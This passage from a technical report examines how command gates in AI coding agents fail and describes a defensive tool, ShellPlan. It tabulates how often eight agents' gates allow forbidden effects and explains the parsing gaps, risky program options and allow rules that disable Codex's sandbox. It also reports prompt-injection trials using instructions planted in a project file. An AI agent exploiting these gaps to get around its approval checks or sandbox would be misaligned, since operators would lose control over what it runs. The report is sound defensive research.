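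In `linux-mcp-server`, the gatekeeper's errors are probably somewhat dependent on the agent's, because users can choose the same model for both roles, and a model may well approve a script that it would have written itself. The joint guidance has a similar weakness where it recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, since several copies of one model are a much weaker check than the same number of independent reviewers.

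Human approval also depends on the gatekeeper by design. If the gatekeeper wrongly accepts a script as read-only, the person is not asked about it and cannot stop it. Asking about every script would remove this dependence, but the extra prompts would cause more fatigue. When a person does review a script, they see a description that the gatekeeper has already accepted, which may make them less inclined to read the code.

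Excess privilege can disable several controls at once. If the agent runs as root, account permissions no longer protect the backup folder, and a harmful script may also be able to loosen the sandbox, erase the local log and delete any copy of the backups on the same machine. The administrator would count four layers of protection, but all four depend on the agent not running as root.

Controls of different kinds are less likely to fail together. The kernel doesn't interpret the description or the planted line, so wording that misleads two models has no effect on it. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends combining a gateway policy with operating-system limits in a sandbox, because neither is enough alone. Both can still fail for the same reason, for example if one administrator configured them in a hurry.

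Wrong refusals also add up. If three controls each independently block 1% of legitimate commands, together they block about 3%, and people who meet too many refusals tend to switch controls off. Another layer therefore has to stop enough additional attacks to justify the work it interrupts. For the web server, removing the agent's write access to the backup folder would probably help more than adding a second gatekeeper, and would interrupt the administrator only when the agent had a good reason to change a backup.

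## November 2026: running exactly the command that was checked

Permission policies, allowlists and gatekeeper models all check a command before it runs. In most coding agents, a shell then interprets the same text again and may do something the check did not cover. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in eight coding agents and built ShellPlan, a gate that runs the command it has checked without passing any text to a shell.

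### Judging a gate by what the command does

A typical gate uses its own parser to work out which programs a line of text will start. If its rules permit those programs, the agent passes the original text to a shell. The shell may interpret the text differently and run a command the gate did not approve, as in the GuardFall tests.

Li defines a violation by a command's observed effects. Let Eff(*s*, *σ*) be the effects of running command *s* on a machine in state *σ*, meaning the programs that start and the lasting changes to files. Let *F* be the set of effects that a policy forbids, and *δ*(*s*) the gate's decision. The gate commits a violation if

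*δ*(*s*) = allow and Eff(*s*, *σ*) ∩ *F* ≠ ∅.

Under this definition, a command that looks alarming but does nothing forbidden can't count against a gate. Li also wrote the policies before testing, whereas Chen and Lin had to infer what denylist writers wanted to block.

Li ran the vendor's unmodified checker on each test command. Li also ran each command with Bash in a container without a network connection, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. The main policy was read-only. It permitted 18 file-inspection programs and a few read-only functions of other tools, and it forbade all lasting file changes.

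A gate's decision and a command's effects can diverge in three places:

- **Parsing.** The gate and the shell divide the text into commands differently. The gate may find one harmless command where Bash finds two.
- **A program's own options.** The gate and the shell agree on the program and its arguments, but the program does more than the rule's author expected, for example by writing a file.
- **The sandbox setting.** The gate's approval changes how the agent confines the command, so an effect that the sandbox would have blocked goes ahead.

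### Results for eight coding agents

One set of 55 test commands came from programs' manual pages. Each used only programs that the read-only policy permitted, but had an effect that the policy forbade. Li also gave the gates 161 harmless commands and 316 that do more than read.

| Agent | Forbidden effects allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands not allowed automatically (of 161) | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
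|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Codex | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 | 48 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Cline | 44 | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 | 53 |

Cline's last two figures come from its standard check, which Li could not match to the read-only policy. The eight tools do not include Claude Code or Cursor. Li left out closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated testing.

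Better parsing did not solve the problem of options. In a separate set of 405 commands with unusual syntax, Codex allowed 3.0% and Roo Code 55.8%, but the two did about equally badly on the 55 commands from manual pages. Mistral Vibe has 15 hand-written guards for particular programs and still allowed 20 of the 55. Its guards list dangerous uses, so they have gaps for the same reason a denylist does.

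Continue had also done best in the GuardFall tests. SC Media credits this to a check that evaluates a command in several parts. But Continue's gate offers little protection when the agent runs unattended, because it then allows shell commands by default.

The parsing failures included a fault in an open-source parser that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use. The fault can hide a second command, so even a rule that explicitly forbids that command doesn't apply. Li has withheld the details until the parser's maintainers can fix it. Qwen Code had a different weakness in the order of its rules. Its gate correctly decided to ask a person about certain commands, but a user's allow rule could override that decision.

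Li then tested the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Forbidden effects occurred with all eight agents and both models, although Continue produced them only in its permissive default mode. In the trials where Li had set up restrictions, 56 of 66 attempts produced the forbidden effect. In six of the ten failures, the model declined to send a command. Qwen Code's gate blocked two attempts, and Mistral Vibe prompted for approval in the other two because the model had reworded the command.

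These prompts asked the agent directly to run the test commands, so the trials show that the failures can happen in real products but don't measure how often they do. In a smaller test, Li planted the instructions in a project's introductory file instead. The attack succeeded in six of eight attempts against OpenCode and six of ten against Roo Code.

### Allow rules that switch off Codex's sandbox

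Codex's read-only sandbox, tested by itself, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But Codex runs commands that match an allow rule without the sandbox, and when Li added allow rules for the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 commands matched. Li calculated the 39 from the gate's decisions and confirmed the behaviour in ten live runs, where Codex never started the sandbox.

Li classifies this as a defect, but OpenAI had documented it. According to OpenAI, the `allow` decision means "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." The change also appears deliberate. *Commit graph*, a copy of Codex's source code history, lists a change from 21 November 2025 that lets commands approved by policy bypass the sandbox.

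The design is sensible because viewing a proposed code change on GitHub requires the network, which the sandbox blocks by default. A rule that only removed the prompt would not let the command work. OpenAI recommends rules for workflows that need a specific exception. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) describes letting engineers' common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

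The design works less well for a program that only displays local files, because it can do its job inside a read-only sandbox. The rule then gives the user little and removes the sandbox's protection against the program's less familiar options. Someone who has chosen a read-only sandbox probably expects it to stay on. Separate settings for skipping the prompt and leaving the sandbox would avoid surprising them.

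The broad `python` rules that Trębacz and colleagues found at OpenAI are also riskier than they appear, because they remove both the prompt and the sandbox for every Python program.

### 171 advisories and few fixes so far

Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass command approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for 58 of them. The other 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An advisory records a reported flaw, not an attack, and a product that many researchers examine will have more advisories. Even so, the total suggests that developers have been fixing individual cases of a recurring problem.

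Li also tried 33 working examples from published advisories on all eight gates. Cline and Qwen Code each allowed 21 of them, and even Continue allowed two.

KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), an article in the German technology press, describes five advisories that appeared within four days in October. Two concerned command gates, in Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. Mistral had fixed its flaw on 12 September, a month before the advisory. Roo Code will not get a fix because its developers archived the project in May, although people can still install it. Li reports that Continue's developers have archived their project too.

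Li reported the new flaws to the developers on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days, until 20 February 2027, before releasing the details. None of the developers appears to have announced a fix by early December. Mistral's September fix did not cover the parser fault, which Li found in a later version of Mistral Vibe.

OpenAI tightened related parts of Codex shortly before Li's report. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, kept a project's configuration and MCP servers disabled in untrusted folders when Codex ran without its interactive interface. Version 0.170.0, released five days later, fixed cases in which Codex lost existing sandbox restrictions. Allow rules still switched off the sandbox in version 0.171.0, which Li tested.

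### How ShellPlan runs a command

ShellPlan extends the old advice to start programs with a list of arguments instead of a line of shell text. Agents write shell text, often joining several programs in one line, so ShellPlan translates the text into argument lists and uses those lists both to check the command and to run it.

Suppose the maintenance agent wants to count the lines in the access log that mention a timeout. It proposes `grep timeout access.log | wc -l`, in which one program finds the lines and another counts them. In simplified notation, ShellPlan's plan is:

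```
program: grep    arguments: ["timeout", "access.log"]
   output goes to
program: wc      arguments: ["-l"]
```

ShellPlan handles the command as follows:

1. It compiles the text into the plan. It supports only part of Bash's language, and refers any command that uses other features to a person.
2. It checks that the policy permits both programs.
3. It compares the arguments with a positive specification for each program, which lists the permitted options and the number of file names the program may receive. It refers anything that the specification does not list.
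4. It fills in any variables and wildcards, and checks the resulting arguments again.
5. It asks the operating system to start each program with exactly those arguments, and connects the output of `grep` to the input of `wc`.

No shell receives the text, so there is no second interpretation that could differ from the first. Sandlock's supervisor applies the same principle to network connections.

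The positive specifications block commands that direct execution alone would allow. An earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of the 55 commands from manual pages, because it correctly ran programs whose options had forbidden effects. Li wrote specifications for 20 common programs. Before starting the version-control program Git, ShellPlan also checks the project's stored settings, since these can name other programs for Git to run.

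ShellPlan never changes the sandbox. If a developer has confined the agent to reading files, that limit still applies after ShellPlan approves a command.

### Two theorems and what they assume

Li proves two theorems about a mathematical model of ShellPlan. One, the single-interpretation theorem, states that if ShellPlan cannot compile a command, or the policy does not permit the plan, ShellPlan starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files. If the policy permits the plan, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a program in the plan that passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only test programs. No part of the command's original text goes to a shell.

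The proof follows the plan's structure. In the model, ShellPlan can start a program only after checking it. A command nested inside another forms a smaller plan, so the same argument applies to it, and the nesting must eventually end.

The effect-containment theorem limits what the programs can do once they are running, provided every program in the plan has a specification. Apart from what trusted helper programs do, such a plan can write only to output files that ShellPlan has checked, temporary files used for sorting, and an index that Git refreshes routinely.

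This theorem requires two assumptions:

- Everything outside the project folder is trustworthy, including installed programs, settings and environment variables. The attacker controls only the files in the project and the text that the agent reads.
- The 20 programs behave as their specifications state.

The second assumption is a claim about real software that no proof can establish. Li tested part of it by checking whether ShellPlan and the programs agreed on which of 1,213 options use the next word as their value. An early round found nine disagreements and the final round found none. Li also tried the permitted Git settings in 765 monitored runs, and no unexpected program started.

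The code can also differ from the model. Li found 15 faults in a first review of the code, eight of them affecting security, and 18 in a second, six of them affecting security. In a third review, none of 21 working attacks got through when ShellPlan was set to read-only, but Li found a remaining gap in how it protects Git's files when the agent may write to the project. The number of faults found in the second review is a reason to expect that other people would find more.

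Some harmful commands fall outside the theorems. The containment theorem does not cover tools that run a project's own code, such as test runners, because anyone who can change the project can change what these tools do. In one test, Li's policy permitted a popular test runner, and 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan allowed had forbidden effects, all caused by the test runner. Li's tests also do not count reading a private file outside the project as a violation.

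On the slow web server, a read-only policy would make ShellPlan refer the stranger's deletion command to the administrator, however the model worded it. If the administrator had permitted deletions, ShellPlan would delete exactly the folder named in the command, even if nobody wanted it deleted.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Li compared ShellPlan with three alternatives on six large commercial models and four smaller ones. Each model attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones. Nobody was available to approve commands, so a command that a gate referred to a person failed, and the model could try something else.

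| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

None of the 90 attack runs against ShellPlan succeeded, but the true success rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 4%. In another 250 attack runs with better-disguised commands, none succeeded against ShellPlan and 146 succeeded with no gate, though Li did the runs with ShellPlan and those with no gate at different times on different machines.

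ShellPlan reduced task completion mostly for the smaller models. The six large models completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without a gate. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with ShellPlan and 33 without a gate. The larger models were better at rewriting a command in a form that ShellPlan supports.

Part of this loss comes from the test's design. Li made four of the ten harmless tasks require shell features that ShellPlan does not support, to see whether models could recover. On the other six, which were ordinary development tasks, the large models completed all 36 runs. ShellPlan referred at least one command in 54 of the 100 harmless runs, and 101 commands in total. In normal use, each referred command could become a request to a person and add to approval fatigue. The four tasks with unsupported features account for 40 of the 54 runs, so ordinary work should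 cause fewer interruptions.

The model judge completed more harmless tasks than ShellPlan but let six attacks through. It also took about six seconds per task, while ShellPlan's delay is too short to notice. A person waiting for a single answer might accept six seconds, but the delay would add up for an agent that runs hundreds of commands.

Li designed the defence, wrote many of the attacks and scored the results, which limits the strength of the zeros as evidence. ShellPlan also allowed none of 4,174 test commands with forbidden effects, but these include the 55 that an earlier prototype had mostly failed to stop. A designer will probably block attacks they have already studied. Other researchers cannot yet attack ShellPlan themselves, because Li plans to release its code after the disclosure period.

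### Recorded sessions and a command service

A more independent test used commands that Li had not written, taken from recordings of 60 coding sessions by other agents. Li fixed the analysis plan, including four predictions, before the first run. One prediction, that ShellPlan's output would always match Bash's, proved false.

In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2%). In the other 12 sessions, from the agent OpenHands, it allowed none of the 108 read-only steps. Every OpenHands command began by changing to the project's folder with `cd`, which ShellPlan does not support. Overall, `cd` and a program for numbering lines caused 198 of the 221 unnecessary referrals. Support for both looks fairly easy to add, but until Li adds it, ShellPlan is unusable with agents that write commands the way OpenHands does.

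ShellPlan also allowed only 434 of the 1,523 shell commands in a public collection. One of the 434 produced different output than it does in Bash. The mismatch did no damage, but an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from it.

A larger limitation is that ShellPlan blocks most file changes. Even under policies that permitted writing to the project, it allowed only two to four of 20 ordinary changes to project files, depending on the policy. It is therefore better suited to inspecting a machine than to repairing it.

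Li also ran ShellPlan as a command service. An unmodified copy of Codex, with its built-in shell turned off, sent commands to a `run_command` tool on a local MCP server. ShellPlan checked them and ran them under an account with few permissions. Five attacks that had succeeded against ordinary Codex failed because ShellPlan referred each one. The service ran outside Codex's own sandbox, so an operator who also wanted kernel limits would have to confine the service separately.

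The same test exposed a flaw that no command service could have caught. Before the model proposed any commands, Codex checked the status of an untrusted project, and this check started a program outside the sandbox that was named in the project's settings. ShellPlan refused the equivalent command when the model requested it, but Codex had run this one itself.
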